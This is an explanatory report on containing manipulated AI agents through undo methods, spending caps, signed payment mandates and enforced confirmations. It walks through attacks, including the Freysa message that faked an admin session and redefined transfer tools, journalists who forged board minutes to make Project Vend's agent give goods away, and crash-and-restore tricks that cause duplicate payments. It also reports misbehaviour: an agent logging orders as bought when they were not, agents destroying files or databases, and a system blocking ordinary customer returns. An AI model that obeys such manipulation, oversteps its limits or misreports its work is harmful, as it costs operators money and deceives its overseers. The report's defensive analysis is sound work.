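Restoring even a perfect backup can erase legitimate work done since it was made. Suppose an attacker gets an agent to change a figure in a report, and a colleague adds a paragraph before anyone notices. Restoring the old file removes both the false figure and the colleague's paragraph.

Waghmare and Sufi tested this in November 2026 with three ways of undoing an agent's edit. The simplest restores the whole file from a saved copy. A more cautious method does so only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file to separate the agent's changes from later ones. Each result in the table held for all four test files.

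| After the agent's edit | Restore whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Original returns | Original returns | Original returns |
| Someone edits another paragraph | Later edit lost | File left as it is | Agent's edit removed, later edit kept |
| Someone edits the same line | Later edit lost | File left as it is | File left as it is |

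In all eight cases where the file contained later work, restoring the whole file erased that work and the merge saved it. In four of them, however, the merge also left the agent's edit in place until a person could resolve the conflict. This is usually better than losing the later work, but an operator who wants to remove a dangerous change quickly may prefer to restore the whole file and recover the colleague's work from a second copy.

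Git's undo command had a similar fault. It removes the latest saved change, called a commit, from the branch, even if a colleague made that commit after the agent's. In both of Waghmare and Sufi's test cases, it removed the colleague's commit and left the agent's. The researchers also had an agent commit during a merge, when Git combines two lines of work and tracks the process with small marker files. The documented undo restored the project's files but not the markers, so Git no longer had a record that a merge was in progress.

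In a database test, the agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the agent's change also erased the row, yet the database matched its original state exactly. A check that only compares the restored state with the original would therefore report success. Waghmare and Sufi's three conditions for exact restoration don't rule this out. An operator needs either a fourth condition, that nobody has built on the changed state, or an undo method that preserves later additions.

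How much an undo recovers can also depend on software that the agent's designer doesn't control. When Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened a browser tab containing an unsaved draft, Chromium and Firefox restored text in a plain text box, but Safari didn't. None of the three restored text in a rich-text editor. A form that saved every keystroke locally recovered the full draft in all three. Test conditions differed between browsers, which may explain some of the differences. Even so, a designer can't class "close tab" as reversible without knowing what is in the tab.

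All these experiments used a few small, artificial cases that Waghmare and Sufi chose to test particular claims. They show that standard undo commands can fail, but not how often.

### Holding changes until someone commits them

Staging avoids many of these problems because the real files don't change until someone reviews the result. After studying the 290 reports, Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that stages every change an agent makes to a user's files.

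YoloFS sits between the agent and the real files. When the agent opens a file for writing, YoloFS copies it to a separate store and sends the edits to the copy. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS marks it as absent but leaves the original in place. The agent's later commands run as though the real files had changed. At the end, the user sees a list of the overall changes and either commits or discards them, neither of which the agent can do.

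YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command changed. If something looks wrong, the agent can go back to an earlier snapshot and try another approach. Going back adds an entry to a journal without erasing anything, so the user can still inspect the abandoned changes.

Zhong and colleagues tested this on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a program meant to check code for errors also deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 let the damage happen in ten projects and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed the damage and reversed it in eight. In the remaining three, it accepted the changes as normal, including a deployment script's deletion of a source folder, but the changes stayed in the staging area, where the user could reject them.

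The eight successes probably overstate how well an agent would respond after a manipulation. In these tests, a command went wrong while the agent was still working for its user. If an injected instruction had told the agent to delete the folder, the agent might have treated the deletion as part of its task, much as it did in the other three cases. The remaining protection is that the agent can't commit its own changes. This depends on the user reading the list, and in 80 of the 290 reports users had let actions through automatically.

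Staging needn't make an agent much less useful. On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. With YoloFS, average interruptions per task fell from 0.9 to 0.4 because most file changes no longer needed the user's permission in advance.

A file system can stage only changes to files. It can't take back a secret that a program has read, so YoloFS asks the user before a program opens a sensitive location, such as the folder that holds login keys. It also can't hold back a request to an outside service. A designer could stage some of those requests separately, for example by having the agent save emails as drafts, but this doesn't work when the next step needs a real answer, such as when an agent must confirm a flight before it can plan the rest of a trip.

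### Sagas

When an agent has to act on outside services as it goes, compensation is often the only kind of undo available. Its standard form comes from databases. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga for long tasks that can't keep everything locked until they finish. A saga splits a task into steps T₁ to Tₙ that each take effect immediately, and pairs every step Tᵢ with a compensating step Cᵢ. If step Tⱼ fails, the software runs

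Cⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₂, …, C₁

which makes up for the completed steps, starting with the most recent.

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a flight, a hotel and a train from the airport. Cancelling costs $50 for the flight and $30 for the hotel.

1. T₁ books the flight.
2. T₂ books the hotel.
3. T₃ tries to book the train, but it is sold out.
4. C₂ cancels the hotel for $30.
5. C₁ cancels the flight for $50.

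The train needs no compensation because the booking never took effect. The traveller has lost $80 and has no trip, but isn't left with a hotel room in a city they can't get to. Undoing the steps in reverse order matters when later steps depend on earlier ones. If the hotel gave a discount for arriving on that flight, cancelling the flight first might lead it to charge the full rate.

The order of the original steps also affects the cost. If the agent had tried the train first, the failure would have cost nothing. A designer should generally put the steps most likely to fail first and those hardest to cancel last. If the flight were non-refundable, the agent should book it only after everything else had succeeded.

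*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this pattern to teams of agents. Chang and Geng worry that a model will lose track of its bookings in a long conversation and leave a hotel reservation active after the flight falls through. SagaLLM records every operation with its inputs, result and compensating action. It also records the dependencies between operations, so it can work out what to cancel when one fails. Chang and Geng describe the outcome of a failed task as a return to the original state. This is only loosely true, because the traveller has still lost $80 and the hotel may have turned away another guest.

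Sagas have a more serious limitation as a defence against manipulation: only a failure triggers compensation. When an agent is manipulated into paying a thief, the bank reports success and no other step fails. The compensating action may be ready, but it won't start until someone notices the theft, and by then the thief may have emptied the account.

Kang and colleagues describe STRATUS, a team of agents that repairs faults in cloud computing systems. It saves a checkpoint before each batch of changes, and a dedicated undo agent keeps a stack of the actions taken. STRATUS then keeps or reverts the batch according to a severity score, even if no step has failed. This could catch a change that completes normally but breaks a server, though it probably wouldn't catch one that copies customer data and leaves every server running.

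### How far back to go

When someone notices a problem partway through a task, they have to decide how much to undo. Zhai and colleagues give a rule for the related case of users who change their minds, called earliest-conflict rollback. The software finds the agent's first compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the user's new wishes, undoes that action and everything after it as far as possible, and continues from there.

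Suppose an agent has searched for flights, booked one, booked a hotel in the city centre and then bought museum tickets. The user now wants a hotel near the airport. The hotel booking is the first step that conflicts with the new request, so the software cancels it and the museum tickets bought after it, but keeps the flight. A full restart would cancel the flight as well.

Zhai and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, rolling back to just before the conflicting action minimizes the total loss. If the agent keeps its first k actions, the loss is the effort of compensating for the later ones plus the work discarded. Neither part can fall as k gets smaller, because the agent undoes more. The agent can't keep the conflicting action, so if that action is number i, the best choice is k = i − 1, the largest value allowed.

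The proof compares only rollbacks to a single point. In the example, it would be cheaper to cancel the hotel and keep the museum tickets, but the rule doesn't include that option. Deciding which later steps to keep requires knowing which ones depend on the hotel, which SagaLLM's dependency records are meant to show.

Zhai and colleagues tested the rule on simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps, such as planning an event, with the model DeepSeek-V3 as the agent. Another model rated the results from 1 to 5. The table gives averages over 144 runs for each method.

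| Method | Quality | Completed steps discarded | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest-conflict rollback | 3.07 | 0.78 | 136,800 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 116,600 |
| Continue without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 | 137,000 |
| Ignore the change | 1.99 | 0 | 110,000 |

The rule produced about the same quality as a full restart and discarded far less work, though it used 17% more tokens. Its main advantage is that it takes fewer actions that affect other people, because the agent doesn't cancel and remake bookings that were fine. The test also suited the rule, since every change of mind contradicted the first compensable action the agent had taken. When users only added a request, continuing without any undo worked just as well.

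The rule needs changing before anyone uses it to repair the damage from a manipulation. It cuts the agent's conversation back to just before the first conflicting action, but the agent usually reads the malicious text earlier than that, so the text would remain in the conversation and the agent could be manipulated by it again. An operator should instead cut the conversation back to before the agent read the text, and treat every later action as suspect, including restorable edits, which the rule skips when it looks for conflicts.

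### Requiring an undo in advance

POLAR, the weakest-step scoring system from Kang and colleagues, blocks any action it can't find a way to undo. An expert first records how to reverse or compensate for each tool's effects, for example that one tool cancels another's bookings. When the agent proposes a call, POLAR builds a sequence of undo steps from these entries and the current data. It doesn't run the sequence, so it may approve an action whose undo would fail, as Git's did.

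Kang and colleagues found little evidence that the search itself made agents do better. In one experiment on airline tasks with the small model Qwen3 8B, the full system raised average task reward by 0.080. A version with almost all its undo entries removed, which blocked nearly every change, raised it by 0.087. The agent may have gained simply because it took fewer actions. Kang and colleagues also built a simplified version of SagaLLM's method for comparison. It improved results in seven of the 18 combinations of model and company, while POLAR improved them in eight.

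In the retail tasks, POLAR's strictness interfered with ordinary customer service. The calls it blocked most often were returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which it counted as having irreversible outside effects but which many customers contact a shop to request. A search for inverse actions tests whether an action can be undone, but a customer-service agent also has to know whether the customer is entitled to the return or exchange.

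### Restoring the agent can repeat the payment

Many agent programs let users restore the agent to an earlier point in its conversation, called a checkpoint, after a crash or a mistake. This can make things worse, because restoring the agent doesn't reverse what it has done to the outside world.

Suppose an agent pays a supplier $500 and then crashes. The software restores it to a checkpoint from just before the payment. The agent now has no record of the payment, so it pays again. Banks and payment companies have long guarded against this with reference numbers. If a program repeats a request with the same number, the bank recognises it and doesn't pay twice. But when a language model writes the request again, it may make up a new number, and the bank then treats the request as a new payment.

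In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simulated bank. The agent repeated the payment in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. They also found reports of repeated or leftover side effects in 12 agent frameworks, which are toolkits for building agents. An attacker who receives the payment and runs a service that the agent contacts afterwards could deliberately cause the crash and collect the money twice. Each payment would look legitimate in the bank's records.

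Restoring an agent can also restore approvals it has already used. If a manager gives the agent a single-use permission to delete one customer's data, the restored agent may still hold the permission with no record of having used it. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, reusing the permission worked both times when the server checked only that it was genuine, but failed when the server kept its own list of used permissions.

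A lost confirmation can cause this even if the agent hasn't been restored. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) ran agents on business tasks in pairs, once normally and once with a fault in which the action took effect but the confirmation never arrived. Two small open models completed 83.5% of the normal runs. In the pairs where the normal run succeeded, only 46.7% of the faulty runs ended correctly. When the software simply retried after an error, 53.3% of trials produced a duplicate, such as a second charge. Sah and colleagues found the same gap between completing normal runs and recovering from the fault in commercial models.

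Reference numbers worked well when the surrounding software created them from the details of the task and the receiving server checked them. On the three tasks whose servers checked them, there were no duplicates and every recovery succeeded. For wire transfers, the recovery rate rose from 65% to 100%. Most of the other servers ignored the numbers, so duplicates across all 12 tasks fell only to 45.4%. An operator can make the agent's software create the numbers, but every service the agent uses must also check them.

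Numbers derived from a request also fail to match if the model changes a detail on the second attempt. Zheng and colleagues therefore propose logging every irreversible call outside the agent. After a restore, a second model would compare each new call with the log. If the new call means the same as an old one, the software would return the old result without acting again. If it differs, for instance in the recipient, the software would block it until someone confirms that the change is intended. Zheng and colleagues haven't built this, and they acknowledge that the second model could make mistakes or be manipulated. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) extends this work by measuring how five frameworks behave when they resume from a checkpoint, and includes a repair for the component that saves and loads the agent's state.

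### Tasks that cross several systems

Real tasks often need several kinds of undo. An agent that updates a product's price might edit a file, change a database and notify a web service, each of which keeps its own history or none. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes giving every task an identifier and including it in each call to each system. To cancel the task, the software would look up everything done under that identifier, restore earlier versions where they exist, and run compensating actions where they don't.

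Nobody has yet made this work across the mix of systems that one agent may touch. It is harder when several agents share the same data, because cancelling one agent's task mustn't undo another's. The reports that Zheng and colleagues collected include a complaint that undo in the coding tool Cursor reverted the work of unrelated agents. It also isn't clear whether the software should cancel a whole task or a single call, or when it should let the agent repair the damage itself. Letting the agent make repairs is a poor option after a manipulation, because it may still be following the attacker's instructions.

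## Transaction limits: capping money, volume and speed

A transaction limit is a cap, enforced outside the model, on the size, number, rate or total of an agent's actions. It limits how much the agent can lose before someone notices a fraudulent payment and can start to undo it. The refund caps in OpenAI's comparison between agents and customer-service workers are an example.

An instruction such as "never refund more than $40" doesn't count, so the payment software itself has to refuse a larger refund.

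### Four kinds of cap

Suppose a shop lets an agent issue refunds. The table shows four caps that the shop could set, with made-up figures.

| Cap | Example | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per action | $40 a refund | One very large payment | Many small payments |
| Per counterparty | $80 a month to any one customer | A customer who keeps coming back | An attacker with many accounts |
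| Per period | $600 in any 24 hours | A fast drain | A slow drain that lasts for months |
| Total | $10,000, after which a person must renew the budget | Any loss above $10,000 | Losses up to $10,000 |

A limit on speed, such as 25 refunds an hour, is a per-period cap that counts actions instead of dollars.

### Working out the worst case

Caps let the shop calculate its largest possible loss before it deploys the agent. Let c be the cap per refund, r the most refunds the agent can issue in an hour, and T the hours until someone notices a problem and stops the agent. In that time the agent can pay out at most c × r × T. If a budget allows at most B over the same period, the loss can't exceed B either. The worst-case loss is therefore

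L = min(B, c × r × T) − R

where R is what the shop can recover afterwards.

Suppose the cap on each refund is $40, the agent can issue 25 refunds an hour, and nobody notices an attack that begins on a Friday evening for 48 hours. With no budget, the agent can pay out 40 × 25 × 48 = $48,000, which is 1,200 times the cap. With a rolling daily budget of $600, the software refuses any refund that would take the last 24 hours' total above $600, so the most the agent can pay out in 48 hours falls to about $1,200. If the shop recovers 30% of that, it loses about $840.

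Once the budget is in place, tightening the other caps achieves little. With the cap per refund halved to $20, the other caps would still allow $24,000 in refunds over 48 hours, so the budget would still limit the worst case to $1,200. Noticing the attack in 24 hours instead of 48 would halve that loss to $600.

R is the least reliable number in the formula. A shop might recover 30% of the money it loses to ordinary mistakes, but an attacker can choose the payments that are hardest to recover. Unless something guarantees recovery, the shop should set R to zero and ask whether it can afford to lose $1,200.

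Software details can also break the bound. If the budget resets at midnight instead of rolling, an attacker who starts late on Friday can take $600 each on Friday, Saturday and Sunday, for $1,800 within the same 48 hours. If the shop runs ten copies of the agent and gives each its own budget, the worst case is $12,000. A single shared budget keeps it at $1,200 however many copies the attacker deceives.

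Copies of an agent can also overspend a shared budget by acting at the same moment. Suppose the agents have paid out $560 and ten of them each check whether there is room for another $40. If they all check before any of them pays, they all find room, and the total reaches $960. To prevent this, the software has to deduct the money from the budget before it makes the payment, and add it back if the payment fails.

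### Slow drains and false alarms

A patient attacker can stay below a daily budget. If honest refunds average $400 a day, the shop's $600 budget leaves an attacker about $200 a day, or $12,000 over 60 days if nobody looks into it. A monthly budget can be proportionally much tighter because busy and quiet days partly cancel out. A shop that averages $12,000 a month might set its cap at $13,000, which would limit the attacker to roughly $1,000 a month instead of $6,000.

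Budgets can also hurt honest customers. At full speed, a deceived agent uses up the $600 in 36 minutes, and then nobody else can get a refund until the next day. That might be enough for an attacker who only wants to cause trouble. The shop can send later requests to an employee instead of refusing them, and it can treat the exhausted budget as an alarm. If someone responds within a few hours, the worst case falls from $1,200 to $600. A slow drain that stays under the budget doesn't trigger the alarm, which makes a monthly cap more important.

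### Split payments and false identities

Many companies let an agent make small payments alone and require approval for large ones. An attacker can then split a large payment into pieces that each fall below the threshold. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) lists this "threshold splitting" among twelve attacks on the approval process. It also notes that approval can't stop anything the policy already allows. An attacker can steal $4,000 from the refund agent through a hundred $40 refunds, none of which looks unusual by itself. The remedy is to apply the threshold to a running total, so that the refund that takes the day's payments past a set amount requires approval, even if it is for $5.

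A running total per customer fails if the attacker can create many false accounts. With a limit of $80 per customer, an attacker with 500 accounts can collect $40,000, and the attack is profitable as long as each account costs less than $80 to create. A shop can raise that cost by tying refunds to purchases. If the software refunds only the card that paid for an order, and never more than the order cost, someone with 500 empty accounts gets nothing. The attacker would have to buy things first, and could gain at most free use of the goods. An overall budget also limits the loss from false accounts, since it applies no matter who receives the money.

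### Harms without a price

The formula measures loss in dollars, so it is much less useful for deleted records or leaked data. An operator can still cap the number of actions, but limiting calls may not be enough. The PocketOS agent erased the company's live database in only a few calls, so a limit on deletion calls per hour would not have stopped it. A limit on the number of records deleted might have helped, and would also keep the damage small enough to repair from a backup.

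A volume cap on data slows bulk theft. An agent that can open only 50 customer records a day would need 2,000 days to copy a database of 100,000. But the cap does little to protect short secrets, such as a password or plans for a merger. Caps on outgoing messages can limit how far an attack spreads, but not the harm a single message does. A limit of one emailed transcript per visitor would have made the chatbots that De Ceukelaire tested much less useful for phishing, but the first phishing email would have been just as harmful.

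An operator could still use the formula by assigning a price to each record, say $5. This may help to compare two designs, but the result is only as accurate as the assigned price, and a single record about certain people could cost far more.

### Freysa

In the Freysa game of November 2024, anyone could pay to send a message to an agent guarding a prize fund. According to SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa*, the model's standing instructions, a public system prompt, forbade it to release the money. But the agent had a tool that could transfer the whole fund to a player and end the game.

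Willison reports in *0xfreysa/agent* that 195 people sent 482 messages, at a price that rose to $444.36 a message. In the message that probably won the game, the player pretended to close the conversation and open an administrator's session. The player then redefined the agent's two tools, claiming that approveTransfer was for incoming money and rejectTransfer for outgoing money, so approving a transfer could never violate the instruction to protect the fund. Finally, the player offered to contribute $100. The agent called approveTransfer and paid out the prize, which Willison values at around $45,000 and The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) at about $47,000.

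Only one message in 482 succeeded, but it emptied the fund. The rising fee limited how many attempts a player could afford, but nothing limited how much a successful attempt could take. If the software had allowed transfers of at most $500 a day, the same trick would have cost $500, and the organisers could have fixed the prompt the next morning. The missing cap wasn't a mistake, because the organisers wanted someone to win. A company that gives an agent direct control of its whole balance risks the same loss without having that reason.

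The winning trick also relied on a false description of what the tool did, rather than a request that the agent break its rule. Under that description, the rule allowed the call. A cap, enforced in code, on the amount leaving the fund would have blocked the transfer however the tool was described.

### Project Vend

Project Vend, the shop that Anthropic let its agent Claudius run, had more limits than Freysa, but people found ways to make it lose money that the limits didn't cover. In the first phase, Anthropic's prompt instructed Claudius to avoid orders much larger than about 30 of each product, but this wasn't an enforced cap. Claudius's orders did have to go through people, because its email tool could reach only the project's partner, Andon Labs, which acted as the wholesaler. But Claudius could change checkout prices by itself. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought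 a lot of metal cubes and then sold them for less than it had paid. Checking purchases without also checking prices couldn't prevent this loss.

In the second phase, a new agent called Seymour Cash acted as chief executive and announced that all financial decisions needed its approval. Anthropic reports that discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which also cost the shop the full revenue. Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. A shop that limits only discounts should expect customers to ask for refunds, so it needs one budget for everything its agent can give away.

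An employee also proposed a contract that a spending cap would have missed. Claudius and Cash were ready to fix a price of $0.65 a pound for 400 pounds of onions to be bought in January. If the market price rose above that, the shop would pay the difference. Signing cost nothing, but at $2 a pound the shop would have owed $540, more than twice the contract's value of $260, and there was no limit on how high the price could go. Another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans onion futures, and Cash cancelled the plan. For contracts like this, a cap has to apply to the most the agent could owe, not just what it pays on the day.

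Anthropic then let journalists at The Wall Street Journal try to break the shop. Joanna Stern's account, which To Vima republished, describes three weeks in late 2025 with nearly 70 people in the chat. After more than 140 messages, one reporter convinced Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it declared a free-for-all. Another told Claudius to stop charging, citing an invented company rule about disclosing someone's identity, and all prices fell to zero. Claudius also approved purchases of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and bottles of wine, then gave them away. Its losses passed $1,000. When Anthropic installed a newer model with Cash as its supervisor, the first reporter forged board minutes suspending Cash's authority, and everything became free again.

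According to Wilkins, in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*, Claudius started with $1,000 and at first needed a person to approve its purchases. Later it could place orders of up to $80 alone. These limits were sensible but incomplete. A PlayStation 5 costs several times $80, so either the cap didn't apply to that order or a person approved it, and neither account makes clear which. The starting balance evidently wasn't a hard limit on total spending, since the shop went into debt. Most importantly, neither account describes any limit on the prices Claudius could set. A rule in the checkout software against selling below cost would have withstood both the invented policy and the forged minutes, because no document in the chat could have changed it.

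The journalists returned the PlayStation, so that loss was largely compensable. The fish still lives in the newsroom.

Newer agents are harder to fool in this way. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a test in which about 25 Fortune editors and reporters asked an Andon Labs agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference. One editor forged a letter on hotel stationery that named senior staff, and Vendo rejected it. But Vendo also lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything the night before the event. A strict limit on orders per hour would have blocked this rush of legitimate orders, which arrived just in time. An agent catching up on late work can place orders as quickly as one under attack, so the operator needs a quick way to raise the limit.

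A total budget also limits losses that come from poor trading rather than trickery. Andon Labs has since opened a San Francisco store run by an agent, and Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes it as short of customers and losing money fast.

### Signed mandates in AP2

The Freysa and Vend agents could start a payment or change a price without proving that a user had authorised it. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which began at Google, requires agents to carry proof of the user's authorisation. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may buy and how it may pay. If the user is present, they sign the exact purchase. Otherwise, they sign a set of constraints in advance.

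*Agents of Commerce*, which explains the protocol's first version, uses the example of someone who wants a particular pair of running shoes as soon as they go on sale. With a top price of $120, the current version would work roughly as follows:

1. The shopping agent drafts an open mandate with the constraints, such as the model, the size and the top price.
2. A trusted surface, which is a screen run by ordinary code and not by a language model, shows the constraints to the user and obtains a signature. The mandate names the agent's cryptographic key, so another agent can't use it.
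3. When the shoes go on sale, the merchant signs the exact order. The agent signs a closed mandate that contains a hash of the order, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the price or the items.
4. The merchant checks the order against the user's constraints. The credential provider, which supplies the means of payment, checks the payment against its own constraints before it releases anything.
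5. The merchant and the payment processor issue signed receipts.

AP2 requires ordinary code to carry out the checks and treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker. If someone manipulates the agent into trying to pay $900, the credential provider refuses the payment. The mandate therefore caps what the agent can spend on one purchase. The specification also recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows, which limits how long an attacker can misuse it.

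The shopping agent may not present another open mandate until it has received a rejection of the last one. This rule is meant to stop it from approving several purchases with one permission, but it depends on the agent's compliance, and an attacker may control the agent. A credential provider that wants a firm limit should therefore keep its own list of used mandates. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, the servers that resisted repeated permissions kept such a list.

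Mandates can't protect a user whose constraints allow a bad purchase. A fraudulent shop can advertise the right shoes for $119 and send nothing, and every signature will be valid. The shop also has no reason to perform the merchant's checks honestly, so the user depends on the credential provider, which sees only the constraints on payment. And because the shopping agent drafts the constraints, a manipulated agent can propose loose ones, which the user may sign without reading closely.

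Few people use AP2 so far. Lumar's *AP2* lists it as being in early pilots in July 2026, three months after it was donated to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for passwordless sign-in.

### Cards and wallets for agents

The card networks are building their own controls. Mastercard wants shopping agents to pay with tokenized versions of the cards people already use, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026). A token is a substitute for the card number. The bank can restrict where the token works and cancel it without replacing the card, so a stolen token is worth much less than a stolen card number. PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026) reports that Visa released a new version of Visa CLI, its wallet for agents, in November.

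Financial technology companies are designing corporate cards that grant different kinds of authority, from a single transaction to a recurring budget. As with the caps in the refund example, a single-use card limits the total, and a card with a monthly allowance limits spending per period. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) points out that an agent can stay within a card's limit and still exceed its authority to buy. A $500 card meant for printer paper could also be used to buy $500 of gift cards unless the issuer restricts the merchants or the goods.

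A prepaid wallet is the simplest way to cap an agent's total spending. If an operator puts $200 in the wallet and gives the agent no other way to pay, the agent can't spend more than $200. The limit disappears if the wallet refills automatically from a bank account, or if the agent can buy on credit.

Shoppers seem to want limits too. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that many remain wary of letting an agent make the final decision to buy. Mastercard's chief digital officer, Pablo Fourez, thinks people will have to gain confidence through use (PYMNTS, *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time*, 2026). Starting with a low cap and raising it is a sensible way to find out whether an agent makes mistakes in ordinary shops. It provides weaker evidence about whether the agent resists manipulation, because an attacker can wait until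 the cap is high enough to be worth the effort.

### Chargebacks, holds and final payments

Whether a payment is compensable depends largely on how the money moves. When a customer pays by card, their bank first authorises the payment and places a hold, which sets the money aside without moving it. The merchant then claims the money, often when it ships the goods, and the banks settle the payment between themselves, usually a day or more later. Before claiming the money, the merchant can release the hold, and the customer pays nothing.

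Even after settlement, the customer can dispute the charge. If the bank accepts the dispute, it takes the money back from the merchant through a chargeback. Customers often have months to dispute a charge, so someone who checks a card statement every few weeks will usually notice it in time.

By contrast, no bank or administrator has the authority to reverse most cryptocurrency transfers once the network has confirmed them, which may take minutes. The sender can only ask the recipient to send the money back. An exchange can freeze an account it manages, and the issuers of some tokens can block stolen ones, but an operator can't count on either happening before the thief moves the money on. For an agent that pays this way, R in the loss formula should be zero, and the budget has to provide all the protection.

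Chargebacks may not cover an unwise purchase that someone talked an agent into making. They are designed for charges that the customer didn't authorise and for goods that never arrived or weren't as described. If the customer gave the agent permission to shop, the bank may decide that they authorised the charge. AP2's mandates and receipts could settle some of these disputes. They help the user if the agent exceeded the signed constraints and the merchant if it didn't. AP2 leaves the rules for resolving disputes to others.

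A chargeback may also just move the loss to someone else. If a thief uses a deceived agent to buy gift cards from an honest shop and spends them, the shop bears the cost of the dispute. And chargebacks only protect people who pay by card. They don't help the plumber's customer who pays by bank transfer, or the shop whose agent hands out refunds, since the shop can't dispute money it sent to its own customers.

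It can, however, delay the refunds. Suppose the software holds each one for H hours before sending it, and an employee can cancel any refund that is still waiting. When someone notices the attack after T hours, only the refunds requested in the first T − H hours have gone out. Without a daily budget, the worst-case loss becomes

c × r × max(T − H, 0)

With the earlier figures, a 24-hour hold cuts the loss from $48,000 to $24,000, and a 72-hour hold cuts it to zero. Adding the $600 daily budget to the 24-hour hold cuts the loss to about $600. Unlike the guessed 30% recovery, these reductions don't depend on the thief's cooperation.

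Delaying refunds makes honest customers wait longer for their money. A shop can reduce this problem by holding only unusual refunds, such as those to new customers, though an attacker who learns the rule will try to pass as an existing customer. Delays also work for cryptocurrency, because a transfer becomes final only after the wallet sends it. If a wallet queues large transfers for a day, an owner who checks the queue can cancel them before they reach the network, which offers no such option.

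## Confirmation steps: tying an approval to one exact action

A delay helps only if the user checks the queue in time. In a confirmation step, the software asks the user to approve one specific action, such as paying the plumber $900, before running it. Manipulation can defeat this step if the agent skips the question or describes the payment falsely, or if the software makes a different payment from the one the user approved.

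### Requested and enforced confirmations

Often the model itself decides when to ask for approval, because its instructions or training tell it to check with the user before doing anything important. An attacker who can manipulate the model into paying a thief may also be able to convince it that the user has already agreed. Summer Yue's instruction to her email agent to wait for her approval had the same weakness, and it failed even without an attacker.

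With an enforced confirmation, the software that executes the tool calls prompts the user and holds each payment until they answer. A manipulated model can therefore request a payment but can't skip the confirmation.

Google's Chrome browser has firmer confirmation checks for some agent actions than for others. According to Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Chrome checks addresses against a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banking and medical ones, and the agent needs the user's confirmation before it opens any of them. The agent also needs permission before Google's password manager signs in to a site. For purchases, payments and messages, however, Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause" first.

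The wording is probably weaker because, on an unfamiliar website, ordinary code can't easily tell a button that buys something from one that opens a menu, so a model has to judge which is which. An agent with a dedicated payment tool doesn't have this problem, because every call to that tool is a payment.

### Two conditions for a useful approval

Kodathala and colleagues compare an agent's approval step with the second proof of identity that many websites require, such as a code sent to a phone. The code protects a customer whose password has leaked, but not one who types both the password and the code into the same fake website. By the same reasoning, they argue that an approval protects an agent's action only under two conditions:

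1. Someone who has taken control of the agent can't produce the approval.
2. The approval covers exactly the action that runs.

A "yes" in the agent's own chat fails the first condition if other people can write there. Kodathala and colleagues cite a two-week security test, *Agents of Chaos*, in which an agent asked for confirmation before a destructive reset, then asked again. Both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, not from the agent's owner. In another case, two agents rightly distrusted an email, then tried to verify their owner's identity through an account that an attacker might have controlled.

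Approving a whole session or a tool in general does not meet the second condition. A user who approves the payment tool so that the agent can pay a plumber has also allowed it to pay a thief.

### The European payment code

European banks already have to meet similar conditions when they confirm online payments. Under the dynamic linking rule in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), the bank must show the payer the amount and the payee, and the code that authorises the payment must be specific to both. If either changes, the code stops working. A thief who intercepts the code for a €900 payment to the plumber therefore can't use it to send €900 to someone else, or €9,000 to the plumber.

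The bank may accept each code only once, and it must block further attempts after at most five failures in a row. It must also protect the information on the payer's screen from tampering. If a phone handles the code or a proof of identity, the bank has to take precautions in case someone has compromised the phone.

The regulation also lets banks skip the confirmation for online payments of up to €30. To guard against someone splitting a large payment into small ones, the exemption applies only while the earlier payments since the last full check total no more than €100 or number no more than five.

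An amount and a payee describe most of what matters about a payment. Other actions have more details that an attacker could change to cause harm. An email has recipients, copied recipients, a subject, a body and attachments, and the attacker needs to change only one of them.

### What an approval has to guarantee

Kodathala and colleagues turn their two conditions into seven requirements. The table gives each one with an example of what can happen without it.

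| Requirement | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Nothing the agent controls can give the approval | A manipulated agent approves its own payment |
| The approval covers every detail of the action | The user approves $900 for the plumber and the software pays a thief |
| Each approval works once and expires | The software pays the plumber twice |
| Trusted code writes the description, using the action itself | The agent describes a payment to a thief as the plumber's bill |
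| An approval for similar actions has fixed bounds | Permission to send one status email becomes permission to email anyone |
| The software limits repeated requests | The agent asks until the user gives in |
| The user's device signs a record that others can verify | Nobody can prove later what the user approved |

To test these requirements, they built a system called ASU (Agent Step-Up), which runs on a separate computer that the agent can't reach. It handles an action as follows:

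1. The agent sends ASU a tool call. ASU puts the call into a standard form and computes a hash of all its details.
2. If the operator's policy requires approval, ASU stores the call and shows the user a card on their phone. Ordinary code builds the card from the stored call.
3. The user approves, and the phone signs a message that includes the hash.
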